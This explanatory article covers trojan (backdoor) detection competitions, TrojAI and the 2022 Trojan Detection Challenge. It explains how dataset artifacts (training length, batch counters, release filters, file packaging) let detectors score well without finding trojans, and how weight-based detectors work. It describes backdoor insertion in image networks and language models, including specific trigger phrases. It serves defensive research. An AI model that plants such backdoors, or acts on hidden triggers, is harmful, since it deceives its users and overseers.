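# Dataset artifacts in trojan detection competitions: how clean and trojaned networks can be told apart without finding a trojan

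## What are these sets of networks, and how can a set give its answers away?

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the trojan. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network still recognises plain stop signs, but it mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square, the trigger, for a speed limit sign. Anyone who can stick a yellow square on a real stop sign can then cause this mistake.

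A trigger can also be a word, a phrase or a colour filter over a whole photograph. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would harm the network's everyday performance and make users suspicious.

Many organisations get their networks from outside suppliers or public repositories and never see the training data. Trojan detection is the attempt to tell whether such a network carries a trojan by inspecting only the finished network, without knowing what trigger to look for.

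### How the competitions work

In a trojan detection competition, the organisers train hundreds or thousands of networks, plant trojans in about half of them and leave the others clean. "Clean" means only that nobody planted a trojan on purpose. The whole collection is called the model population. NIST's *image classification aug2020* describes a typical part of one, with 1,104 networks that are each more than 99% accurate at recognising invented traffic signs pasted onto road scenes. Half of them are trojaned. Entrants are scored on a detector, a program that takes in a network and returns a number for how likely it is to be trojaned.

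The organisers divide the networks into three sets. They release the training set with its labels so that entrants can learn what clean and trojaned networks look like. They keep the test set private and use it to score submissions on a public leaderboard. They also keep a holdout set private, because a team that can submit repeatedly can tune its detector to the test set. A detector that does well on the test set but badly on the holdout set has overfitted. One early image round had 1,000 training networks and 100 each for test and holdout.

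The largest effort of this kind is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in 2019, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, says that the evaluation team generated 19,264 networks for its rounds, roughly half of them trojaned. They range from tiny networks that flag malicious PDF files to language models with nine billion parameters. Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on isolated machines so that no one could examine the withheld networks by hand. The organisers released fewer training networks over the years, and in some rounds they released just one clean network and one trojaned one.

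The other main case is the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference with a $50,000 prize pool. Its detection track used 3,000 image networks, again half of them trojaned, split evenly into training, validation and test sets. The validation set served the same purpose as TrojAI's test set. According to the competition's *Tracks* page, entrants could submit predictions for the validation set five times a day, but for the test set only five times in total. To make the trojans hard to find, the organisers started from clean networks and trained the trojans in, with penalties for differing from clean networks. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that the winning team still separated the two groups almost perfectly, scoring 99.98%, while the best of three well-known older detectors scored 73.7%.

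That score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a detector that gives every trojaned network 0.51 and every clean one 0.49 has an AUC of 1.0.

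Cross-entropy is harsher because it treats the detector's numbers as probabilities. If the detector gives probability *p* to the correct answer for a network, the penalty is −ln *p*, and the score is the average penalty over all networks. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.69. The penalty is 0.11 for a detector that is 90% sure and right, 2.30 for one that is 90% sure and wrong, and infinite for one that is certain and wrong. The detector that answers 0.51 and 0.49 ranks the networks perfectly but scores 0.67, hardly better than guessing.

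TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy and set the Round 1 threshold at 0.3465, half the score for guessing. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of about 71% would meet it. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists holdout results for five submissions that had passed on the test set. The best had a cross-entropy of 0.225 and an AUC of 0.971. Two missed the threshold, with cross-entropies of 0.399 and 0.414, though their AUCs were close to 0.895. Because teams worked hard on calibrating their probabilities and clipped them to avoid the worst penalties, the programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

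Detectors mostly follow one of two strategies. Weight analysis classifies a network from the numbers stored in it, without running it. It is quick, and it usually learns from labelled examples which patterns in the numbers go with the label "trojaned". Trigger inversion runs the network and searches for an input pattern that makes it misbehave, treating a suspiciously effective pattern as the sign of a trojan. It takes far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues think it was arguably the more successful of the two in TrojAI's rounds.

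### What a detector may be responding to

The labels in these sets record how the organisers made each network, and nobody checked them against the finished networks. In TrojAI's Round 1, NIST found four networks that were labelled "poisoned" but had no trigger because of a software bug. Two were in the training set and two were in the test set. A detector that flagged the two in the test set was scored as correct, although neither contained a trojan.

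Four networks out of 1,200 hardly affect anyone's score, but the bug shows that a detector, which is scored on predicting the label, can use anything that correlates with the label. One such signal is the trojan's mechanism, meaning whatever in the network connects the trigger to the wrong answer. Another is an insertion by-product, a change that one way of inserting trojans leaves behind and another might not. A third is an artifact, a difference that comes from how the organisers put the set together and has nothing to do with trojans. An artifact that a detector uses is a shortcut cue.

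In another track of the 2022 challenge, entrants received networks they knew to be trojaned and had to mark the trigger's location and shape in the image. The organisers scored each guess by dividing the area it shared with the true trigger by the total area the two covered. The winning method scored 28.4%, against 5.5% for a standard detector adapted to the task, and its guesses overlapped the true trigger most of the time. Each network's trigger was in its own randomly chosen place, so knowing that a network was trojaned didn't help locate the trigger. To do this well across hundreds of networks, a method has to pick up something about each particular trojan.

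Trigger inversion does not always find the attacker's pattern. It may instead find another pattern that breaks the network, which is weaker evidence of a trojan. Networks without any trojan also have inputs that fool them, called adversarial examples, and some networks are bad at telling two classes apart. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms from both sources as a problem throughout TrojAI that teams had to build filters against.

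A TrojAI round on language models provides an example of an insertion by-product. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the organisers inserted the trojan by further training the model on many texts that contained it. The trojan only required the model to react when a user typed the phrase, but the training also taught the model to produce it. Given "mercury", the model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", which had rarely followed that word in its ordinary training data. A detector could therefore catch the trojan by looking for odd phrases that the model completed with unusually high probability. This is real evidence of tampering, since nothing in a clean model's training would lead it to memorise such a phrase, but an attacker who inserted the trojan differently might not leave this evidence.

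A more recent detector had a similar problem. In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that looks for a memorised trigger in text that a suspect language model writes freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this approach on a different backdoor, which responds to an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. The by-product that the scanner needs was almost absent from this trojaned model. Of 512 freely written passages, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have set it off.

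The clearest artifact on record comes from the 2022 challenge. On 20 July 2022, co-organiser Mantas Mazeika announced in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022) that a participant had found a loophole in the detection track's validation networks. The post does not name the loophole, but it adds a rule against using features of that sort and gives two examples: differences in the Python classes (the code templates behind the stored networks) and a counter in the batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals inside a network and count the batches of data they process during training. A trojan does not depend on this count, but if trojaned networks happened to process more batches than clean ones, a one-line program could separate the two groups by the count alone.

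The organisers released a new validation set within five days and cleared the leaderboard. The first release of the *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (2022) is now marked as deprecated because of the loophole. One of the standard detectors scored nine points lower on the replacement set, which mmazeika attributed to chance variation in the trojans.

The new rule also allowed anything derived from a network's trained weights. A referee can apply this rule, but it doesn't separate trojans from artifacts. The weights depend on the whole training run, including its length and starting point, so they can contain an artifact as easily as a counter can.

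When a cue is in the weights, it can be hard to say what kind it is. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined the size of the weights in networks from TrojAI's September 2022 image round. Average weight size separated clean from trojaned networks no better than chance, even though one might expect a trojaned network to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. But a classifier given the size of each block of weights separately judged 64% of unseen networks correctly. Huster and colleagues say they have no strong explanation for this link between weight sizes and the label. It could come from the trojan, the way the organisers inserted it, or some unnoticed difference in how they trained the two groups.

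### An invented example

Suppose the organisers of a small competition train 100 trojaned and 100 clean networks. For convenience, they train most of the trojaned networks for 20 epochs (full passes through the training data) and most of the clean ones for 10.

| | 20 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned networks | 80 | 20 |
| Clean networks | 20 | 80 |

A detector could use only one rule, labeling a network trojaned if it was trained for 20 epochs and clean otherwise. It would correctly classify 80 of the trojaned networks and 80 of the clean ones, so its accuracy would be 80%.

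Its AUC is also 0.80. There are 10,000 ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one. In 6,400 of them (80 × 80), the trojaned network was trained for longer, so the detector ranks the pair correctly. In 400 (20 × 20), the clean network was trained for longer, so the detector ranks the pair incorrectly. The other 3,200 are ties and count as half, which brings the total to 8,000 out of 10,000. If the detector outputs calibrated probabilities of a trojan, 0.8 for a network trained for 20 epochs and 0.2 for one trained for 10, its cross-entropy is 0.50, which is much better than guessing.

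A detector can score this well without any information about trojans, and nobody has to write the rule down or even know about it. Longer training changes the weights, and a classifier that learns from weights and labels will pick up the effect of the extra epochs if that is the easiest difference to find. Testing on the holdout set won't reveal the problem if the organisers drew it from the same 80–20 mixture, because the detector will score about 80% there too and pass the check for overfitting. On the *Results* page for its leaderboard, NIST cautions that a score reflects performance on the dataset in question and does not measure a detector's general quality.

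Matching the epochs across the two groups exposes the rule. Suppose the organisers start again and train 50 networks in each group for 20 epochs and the other 50 for only 10. The detector now classifies half of the trojaned networks and half of the clean ones correctly, so its accuracy drops to 50% and its AUC to 0.50. If it still outputs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its cross-entropy rises to 0.92, worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. A detector that had also picked up some trace of the trojan would get worse but stay above chance.

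## What differences arise when clean and trojaned networks are made?

In the invented example, the organisers trained the two groups for different lengths of time for convenience. Real organisers usually draw the settings for both groups from the same lists, but the groups can still end up different. A trojaned network has to learn something that a clean network does not, and the organisers have to check that it did. Both the extra learning and the check can change the trojaned group in ways unrelated to the trigger.

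The table follows a population from the first choices to the published files.

| Step | Possible difference between the groups | Evidence from real competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and task data | One group has more networks of a certain design or dataset | Possible only |
| Seeds and starting weights | Trojaned networks start from finished clean ones | Documented in the 2022 challenge |
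| Training settings | Organisers adjust settings until the trojan works | Documented for the mix of clean and poisoned data, possible for other settings |
| Poisoned data | More training steps, later stopping, larger weights | Possible; TrojAI left training length uncontrolled in one round |
| Ordinary accuracy | Trojaned networks make more mistakes, or fewer | Documented for networks that entrants made in the 2022 challenge |
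| Selection for release | Filters remove some kinds of trojaned network | Filters documented, resulting imbalance possible |
| Packaging | Files differ in code or stored counters | Documented in the 2022 challenge |
| Labels | A "clean" network has a trojan, or a "trojaned" one has none | Documented in TrojAI |

### Before training starts

A round usually includes several network designs and datasets. A detector can identify a network's design from the number and shape of its layers, so if one design were more common among the trojaned networks, the detector could use it to guess better than chance. In the detection track of the 2022 challenge, Mazeika and colleagues divided the networks evenly among four image datasets and used one design for each dataset, except that two closely related datasets shared a design.

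Organisers who leave such choices to chance will get some imbalance. Suppose they toss a coin to choose between two designs for each of 60 clean and 60 trojaned networks. The share with the first design will typically differ between the groups by about 9 percentage points. With six networks in each group, the typical difference is 29 points. Many settings can also be unbalanced. Reese and colleagues count 60 recorded parameters for the networks in TrojAI's February 2021 image round and 141 in the September 2022 round.

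Whether a chance imbalance helps a detector depends on how the organisers make the training, test and holdout sets. If they draw the settings separately for each set, an imbalance in one is unlikely to recur in the others, and a detector that relies on it will do badly on the leaderboard. If they randomly divide one large population of networks, all three sets will tend to share its imbalances. An imbalance with a systematic cause recurs in either case.

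The random seed is a number that fixes a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. In TrojAI's early image rounds, every network started from a different seed, so the starting weights gave no clue to whether a network was clean or trojaned. In the 2022 challenge, the trojaned networks began as finished clean ones, so they had an extra stage of training. A counter of processed batches would record this stage unless the organisers reset it or gave the clean networks the same amount of extra training. Starting from shared weights also makes the trojan easier to spot, as the section on starting weights explains.

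The organisers then choose the training settings. TrojAI's llm-pretrain-apr2024 round used Llama 2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. The organisers varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the batch size and the number of epochs (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16). According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, they retrained all the weights in half of the models and used LoRA, which uses less computation because it trains only small added matrices, in the other half. Clean models can have any of these settings too, but some settings, such as the trigger phrase and the share of poisoned training data (1% or 2%), exist only for trojaned models.

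When a trojan fails to take hold, organisers may train the network for longer or raise the learning rate, and they have no reason to do the same for clean networks. TrojAI's organisers had to find suitable settings for their trojaned game-playing agents, which learned in a mixture of normal and poisoned game worlds. Reese and colleagues report that each trojan tended to have a "sweet spot" in the mixture, which depended on the game, the trigger and the training method. Clean agents have no such mixture to tune. But if organisers tune only the trojaned networks on a setting that clean networks also have, such as the learning rate, that setting starts to predict the label.

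### What poisoned data does to training

A network trained on poisoned data has to learn the ordinary task and an exception to it. Adding poisoned images can also lengthen training, even when the number of epochs is the same. Suppose a clean network trains on 10,000 images in batches of 100, which takes 100 steps per epoch and 2,000 steps in 20 epochs. If the organisers add 2,000 poisoned images for a trojaned network, it takes 120 steps per epoch and 2,400 in all. The records would show 20 epochs for both networks, but the trojaned one would have trained for 20% more steps. Replacing 2,000 clean images with poisoned ones would keep the steps equal but give the trojaned network fewer ordinary examples.

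Many organisers train each network until its performance on held-back data stops improving, rather than for a fixed number of epochs. A trojaned network may take longer to reach that point because it is also learning to respond to a trigger. In TrojAI's February 2021 image round, the organisers did not control the number of epochs, so it could have differed between clean and trojaned networks without anyone intending it, though it need not have.

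Training every network for the same length removes this problem but can create another. For a 2022 round on networks that recognise malicious PDF files, the organisers trained the final set of networks for 30 iterations at the same learning rate. If the trojaned networks in such a round have more to learn, they may be less fully trained when training ends. Organisers can match the two groups on length of training or on how well they have learned by the end, but may not be able to match them on both.

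Longer training also tends to move weights further from their starting values, and often makes them larger unless the organisers use a setting that shrinks them. Training one group for longer is therefore one possible source of the link that Huster and colleagues found between weight sizes and the label.

Trojaned networks may also have been trained on different kinds of images. In many TrojAI image rounds, a trigger worked only on certain classes, in certain places or in certain colours. To teach the network these limits, the organisers also put the coloured polygons used as triggers on images where they were meant to have no effect, and kept the correct labels. If the clean networks in a round were trained without any such polygons, a detector could separate the two groups by testing whether a network had been trained on images containing them.

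One of the game-playing rounds carried a similar risk. Agents had to move across a grid while avoiding randomly placed lava squares, and the trigger was five lava squares arranged in a cross. Such a cross rarely occurs by chance, so the organisers could generate layouts that were certain to contain one. An agent trained on many of these layouts has a trojan, but it has also had unusual training experience. Clean agents would need to be trained on the same layouts, with the normal rewards, to rule out this second difference.

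### Accuracy and adversarial examples

Reese and colleagues call a network's misclassification rate and overall accuracy "significant confounders" in trojan detection, because a network that repeatedly mistakes one class for another could contain a trojan or could simply be badly trained.

Trigger inversion is especially prone to this error. Suppose a clean network, shown a 30 speed limit sign, is usually only slightly more confident in 30 than in 80. A search for a small patch that changes the network's answer from 30 to 80 will then succeed easily, and the detector will report a trojan. TrojAI put at most four triggers in one network partly because adding more increased the risk of mistaking the network's errors for trojans.

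Accuracy can also be a shortcut. If learning the exception slightly lowers trojaned networks' accuracy on ordinary images, a detector can rank networks by their mistakes without looking for a trigger. Requiring all networks to be highly accurate doesn't rule this out. NIST's *image classification jun2020* describes the networks in TrojAI's first round as more than 99% accurate, so their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, but the AUC depends only on their order. If every clean network were 99.6% accurate and every trojaned one 99.2%, a detector that measured accuracy precisely would have an AUC of 1.0. Precise measurement takes many images, though. With 1,000 test images, this difference is only four mistakes, not much more than the chance variation between samples of images.

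Accuracy, or a closely related measure, did separate the groups in one track of the 2022 challenge. Entrants in this track made trojaned networks, and the organisers scored them on how badly three detectors performed. One detector used accuracy and another used specificity, meaning how normally a network behaves when it sees the wrong trigger. The scoring rewarded entrants for pushing the AUCs of these two detectors below 0.5, and entrants apparently made their networks look cleaner than clean ones. Reversing the answers of a detector with an AUC of 0.3 gives an AUC of 0.7, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the answers would have detected the submitted trojans better than chance.

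Adversarial examples can also be mistaken for trojan triggers. An attacker finds one by searching for a change to the input that fools a finished network, without tampering with its training. A detector also has access only to the finished network, where a patch on a sign can cause a wrong answer whether or not someone trained the network to respond to it. Some adversarial patterns work on many different images, which makes them even more like triggers.

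TrojAI's organisers tried to widen the gap between clean and trojaned networks by making them as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. To make them resistant, they used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. Detectors still raised false alarms, and adversarial training may have added to them. Reese and colleagues found that the clean networks that detectors most often misclassified in the February 2021 image round tended to have had the strongest form of adversarial training.

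### Selection for release

After training, the organisers test each network to decide whether it is good enough to publish. They want clean networks that perform their task and trojaned networks that also have a working trojan. A trojan that usually fails would make a poor test for detectors, and it would be hard to justify labelling the network as trojaned.

In TrojAI's August 2023 question-answering round, a trojaned network needed an F1 score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and on questions with the trigger. F1 measures how well the network's answer overlaps with the expected one, and a perfect match scores 1. For llm-pretrain-apr2024, a trojaned model needed an attack success rate above 0.95 for every trigger it contained and a score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25. The 2022 challenge similarly required attack success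 rates above 97% for networks that entrants made themselves.

The organisers can apply an accuracy requirement to both groups, but a requirement on attack success rate can only remove trojaned networks, because clean networks have no trigger. If trojaned networks with a particular training setting fail it more often, that setting becomes less common in the trojaned group but not in the clean group.

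Suppose the organisers train 100 trojaned networks for 10 epochs and 100 for 20. Longer training makes the trojan more reliable, so 40 of the 10-epoch networks and 90 of the 20-epoch networks pass the filter. The organisers then publish these 130 trojaned networks alongside 130 clean ones, of which half were trained for 10 epochs and half for 20.

| | 20 epochs | 10 epochs | Share trained for 20 epochs |
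|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned, before the filter | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Trojaned, published | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Clean, published | 65 | 65 | 50% |

A detector that labels every network trained for 20 epochs as trojaned correctly classifies 90 of the trojaned networks and 65 of the clean ones, or 155 of 260 (about 60%). Its AUC is also 0.60. The organisers had matched the number of epochs perfectly between clean and trojaned networks before the filter, so a check of their training plan would have found nothing wrong.

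The size of the effect depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates. If a proportion *a* of the long-trained trojaned networks and a proportion *b* of the short-trained ones pass, the share of published trojaned networks that were long-trained is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the rule's accuracy is ¼ + *a*/(2(*a* + *b*)). This is 50% when the pass rates are equal and 75% when no short-trained network passes, which is the most this rule can achieve while the clean group stays evenly divided.

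A detector can combine several such weak cues. If the filter also favoured a high learning rate by the same ratio, independently of the epochs, a detector that counted how many of the two settings pointed to a trojan would have an AUC of 0.64. A filter that slightly favours many settings could give a detector a respectable score.

The conditions for this existed in the real llm-pretrain-apr2024 round. The organisers trained 209 models for between 1 and 16 epochs each and published at most 24. (NIST lists two training and 12 test models, while Reese and colleagues count 12 of each.) An imbalance in epochs is only a possibility, but indirect evidence suggests that the filter favoured a certain kind of trojan. The organisers had trained some models to give the trojan's response immediately after the trigger and others to give it anywhere later in the text. Researchers in the programme fitted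 linear probes to the first 40 models, published or not. These are simple classifiers that use a model's internal signals to judge whether its trojan is active. The probes' accuracy correlated at 0.94 with immediate responses and at 0.82 with the attack success rate.

Two quantities that correlate this strongly with a third must also correlate with each other, here by at least 0.94 × 0.82 − √((1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.82²)), or about 0.58. Trojans with immediate responses therefore tended to be more successful, so more of them very probably met the requirement of 95% success. They were also easier to read with probes, which had an average AUC of 0.998 for immediate responses and 0.865 for the others. These figures suggest that the published trojans were not typical of those the organisers had made. They do not show how easily a competition detector would find the trojan, because a probe needs text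 containing the trigger, which a detector doesn't have.

Requiring every trigger to pass also removes a larger share of the models with several triggers. If each trigger independently had an 80% chance of passing, 80% of the models with one trigger would qualify, but only 51% of those with three.

### The leftover networks

TrojAI's organisers kept many of the networks they did not use and later released 28,235 of them separately, more than the official rounds contain. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), NIST's catalogue entry for this collection, says that some were extras, while others failed the requirements for accuracy or attack success or were left out for other reasons. NIST warns that the networks "should not be considered high quality" and may be unfit for their stated purpose.

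The total includes some networks that were surplus from producing trojaned networks in bulk, so it is not a count of rejected networks. More than half of the leftovers, 15,464, come from the March 2021 round on networks that classify text as positive or negative, for which the organisers published 2,664. The list also has no entry for llm-pretrain-apr2024, although the organisers left at least 185 of its models unpublished. To study how selection affected a round, researchers would need to know why each network was left out, as well as its settings.

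Researchers in the programme tested how detectors cope with trojans that fail the attack requirement. For the question-answering round, they took unpublished networks that did well on ordinary questions but scored below 0.75 on triggered ones, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. They ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on these networks and on the clean networks from the official test set. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, which suggests that the detectors did not depend on the trojan being reliable. However, the unpublished trojaned networks included slightly more that did poorly on ordinary questions, so a detector that partly responded to poor training could have kept its score for that reason.

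The result for llm-pretrain-apr2024 was very different. The researchers ran the leading detectors on 12 unpublished models whose triggers all had attack success rates below 95%. Four teams' detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their results on the unpublished models varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but such a large drop is hard to attribute to chance. Low attack success may not fully explain it. If the filter favoured immediate responses, the unpublished models probably contained more delayed ones, which may also have made the trojans harder to detect.

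### Packaging

Finally, the organisers save each network to a file, which can reveal whether the network is clean or trojaned even if the weights do not. For example, if they use different programs for clean and trojaned networks, the files might differ in size, creation date, numerical precision, the names of their code templates, or leftovers from training such as the batch counter. If the organisers save all the clean networks first and number them in order, the two groups can be told apart by file name alone.

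The loophole in the 2022 challenge was probably of this kind, but such a loophole is only a possibility in TrojAI. For example, a LoRA model can be stored as a small file of additions to the original model, while a fully retrained model needs a complete set of weights. Using LoRA for half of the models in a round does no harm if it is used for half of the clean models and half of the trojaned ones, but if most of the LoRA models are trojaned, the file format becomes a cue.

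Packaging cues are easy to remove once somebody notices them, because the organisers can resave all the networks in one format. Resaving does not remove differences in the weights.

### When a clean network is not clean

The labelling error in TrojAI's first round had a counterpart in March 2021, when some of the networks labelled clean were in fact poisoned.

A network can also acquire something like a trojan without any error by the organisers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the network may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. Somebody who wanted to hide a base could then build a pitch on it, and the pitch would work much like a trigger, although nobody planted the weakness. The final report calls such a weakness a "natural trojan", though one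 of its chapters prefers "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent.

TrojAI's organisers had a related problem with their own task data. In a February 2024 round, the networks had to recognise malicious internet traffic from the first bytes of a connection. Those bytes included the machines' addresses, so a network could learn to classify traffic by the addresses alone. The organisers randomised the addresses for the next round on the same task.

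If natural trojans are common, some false alarms are not really mistakes by the detector. Researchers in the programme looked for candidates in the first 12 rounds. They took each team's best submission and picked out the clean networks that at least half of these submissions misclassified. In nine rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean networks qualified. In the other three, only one or two networks did.

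They then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random selections from the same round, and flagged a setting if the candidates were more unusual than 95% of the random selections. In February 2021, the only flagged setting was the strength of adversarial training. This test will flag about one irrelevant setting in 20, so a single flag is weak evidence, but adversarial training was flagged again in March 2021. In that round, half of the candidates were also trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. The March figures need particular caution because the round had 36 candidates, more than any other, and some of them may have been among the networks that were poisoned by mistake.

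A network can fool many detectors without containing anything like a trojan, so the researchers also looked for natural triggers directly. They searched each network in the September 2022 image round for a patch that would reliably make it classify one traffic sign as another. The patches varied in size and position, and the smallest ones on the sign resembled the triggers the organisers had planted.

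Large patches fooled clean and trojaned networks alike, because they more or less covered the sign or became the most prominent thing in the picture. Small patches on the sign had success rates above 80% only on trojaned networks. Many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trojan. When the search started from a class that the trojan affected, 73% of the highly successful patches led to the same wrong answer as the planted trigger. Once the researchers set aside patches that shared a starting class or a wrong answer with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned networks looked much the same. No small patch on a sign then had a success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

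Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted trojans, and that they do not appear to have distorted the programme's scores. The evidence supports the first conclusion well for the round they studied. It supports the second less well, because that round had only one clean network that at least half of the teams got wrong. A round with many false alarms would have been a better test of whether natural triggers cause them.

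Another experiment measured natural weaknesses without searching for patches. The researchers trained a network on satellite images of about 60 kinds of facility, and then checked whether its error rate depended on things that should not matter, such as the time of day. For each kind of facility, they compared the error rate *p* among *n* images with a certain feature to the error rate *p*′ among *n*′ images without it. With *p*\* as the error rate for all these images together, the score was

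(*p* − *p*′) / √(*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)).

A score beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. For military facilities, the score for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning was −14.3, meaning the network made fewer errors in that hour than at other times. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which inflates the score, but hardly to this level. The score also grows with the number of images, so even a very high or low score can reflect a real difference that is too small for an attacker to exploit. The researchers proposed comparing such scores with detectors' false alarms but left this for future work.

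For language models, the evidence on natural trojans is weaker still. The final report describes them as harmful behaviour that a model picks up from biases or accidental patterns in ordinary training data, where an existing pattern in the text acts as the trigger. However, all the trojaned models in its experiments had planted triggers. One was a version of Llama 2 that gave harmful answers when a prompt ended with "CalatheaOrnata". Two were versions of Google's Gemma 2, one of which became condescending at the word "thick" and the other at "seriously". In five prompts for each word, the Gemma model triggered by that word gave it more attention than the clean model or the other trojaned one did. A natural trojan might affect attention similarly, but the experiments did not include one.

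## How do detectors classify a network from its weights alone?

Weight analysis avoids the natural weaknesses that can mislead trigger inversion, but nobody has a general description of what a trojan looks like in the weights. Most developers therefore compute some numbers from each labelled network and train a standard classifier to find the combination that best predicts the label. A few detectors instead test for a specific effect that a trojan is predicted to have on particular weights.

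### Summarising each layer

One of TrojAI's research teams, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), built its detector on summary statistics of the weights. According to Reese and colleagues, the detector computes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each layer's weights, along with measures of the distribution's shape. It also computes several norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, such as the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). For image networks, the team could compute the same statistics for each channel of a layer, which can reveal local changes that a figure for the whole layer would hide.

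Unlike the mean and median, a layer's singular values depend on how its weights are arranged. The weights form a matrix that turns one list of signals into another, and the largest singular value is the most the matrix can stretch any input. The others give the stretch in further directions. A layer with singular values of 3, 3 and 3 stretches inputs equally in three directions, while one with 3, 0 and 0 responds to only one direction. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is 3 for the first layer and 1 for the second. A trojan that added one strong response to a layer might change these measures even if the mean and median barely moved.

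The detector passes all these numbers to a random forest or a gradient boosting machine. Both combine many decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the largest weight in the third layer exceeds 0.8. Training selects the questions that best separate the labelled trojaned networks from the labelled clean ones.

An artifact can enter at this last step, because the labels determine which questions go into the trees, though they play no part in computing a mean or a norm. If the organisers trained the trojaned networks for longer, and the third layer has larger weights as a result, a question about the size of those weights will improve the predictions, so the training procedure will keep it.

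Research outside trojan detection shows that simple statistics of a network's weights can be used to infer how it was trained. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image networks with randomly chosen settings and tried to infer those settings from the finished weights. For 3,000 networks of one fixed design, they summarised each layer by the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles of its weights and of the differences between neighbouring weights, which gave 480 numbers per network. A linear classifier used these numbers to identify the training dataset, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and the activation function, and did not do much worse than a deep network given all 92,868 weights. The clues were often in one kind of weight, and most of the information about the optimiser, for instance, came from the bias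 weights of the convolutional layers.

A simple model can also estimate a network's ordinary accuracy from its weights. In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) summarised the weights in each layer of their image networks by their mean and quintiles, then fitted a linear model to predict test accuracy. On held-out networks, its R² was 0.54 for one image dataset and about 0.9 for the other three, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They deliberately included badly trained networks, so accuracy would be harder to predict in a competition round where every network is more than 99% accurate.

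Weights can also reveal how long a network was trained, which was the cue in the invented example. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which learned summaries of the weights predicted a network's epoch, accuracy and training settings. None of these studies involved trojans. They show that the ICSI detector's inputs can contain artifacts, but not that the detector used any.

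It seems to matter which layer a statistic comes from. A team from SRI International, also in TrojAI, described networks by histograms of their weights and singular values, but treated the layers as interchangeable so that the detector could handle unfamiliar designs. In round 12, on malicious PDF files, this detector had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.99 for ICSI's. The two detectors differ in other ways, but the final report gives the assumption about layers as a possible reason for SRI's weaker results. Similarly, in the September 2022 image round, Huster and colleagues found weight sizes useful when measured block by block but not when averaged across the network.

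### Drawing a boundary through the raw weights

Huster's team asked whether anyone needs summary statistics at all. Their method writes out all the weights of a network as one long list and looks for a linear rule: multiply each weight by a coefficient, add up the results and call the network trojaned if the total is high enough. For network *i* with weights *x*ᵢ, the probability of a trojan is

*p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b*))),

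where *w* is the list of coefficients, *w* · *x*ᵢ is the sum of the weights times their coefficients, and *b* is a constant. This is logistic regression. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

over the *N* training networks, with *y*ᵢ = 1 for a trojaned network and 0 for a clean one. The quantity is the same cross-entropy that TrojAI used for scoring.

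The rule works only if each weight is in the same place in every list, so each network design gets its own classifier. When networks of one design have different numbers of classes, their final layers differ in size, so the method leaves those layers out.

A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, while a round offers perhaps 50 networks per design. The method therefore discards nearly all the weights in two steps. First it fits a separate classifier to each tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weights), checks it on training networks set aside for the purpose, and keeps the 25 tensors with the best average AUC. Without this step, a table of 20 million word weights could crowd out a small normalisation layer that is more informative. The method then treats every remaining weight as a detector by itself and ranks the weights by

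σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|,

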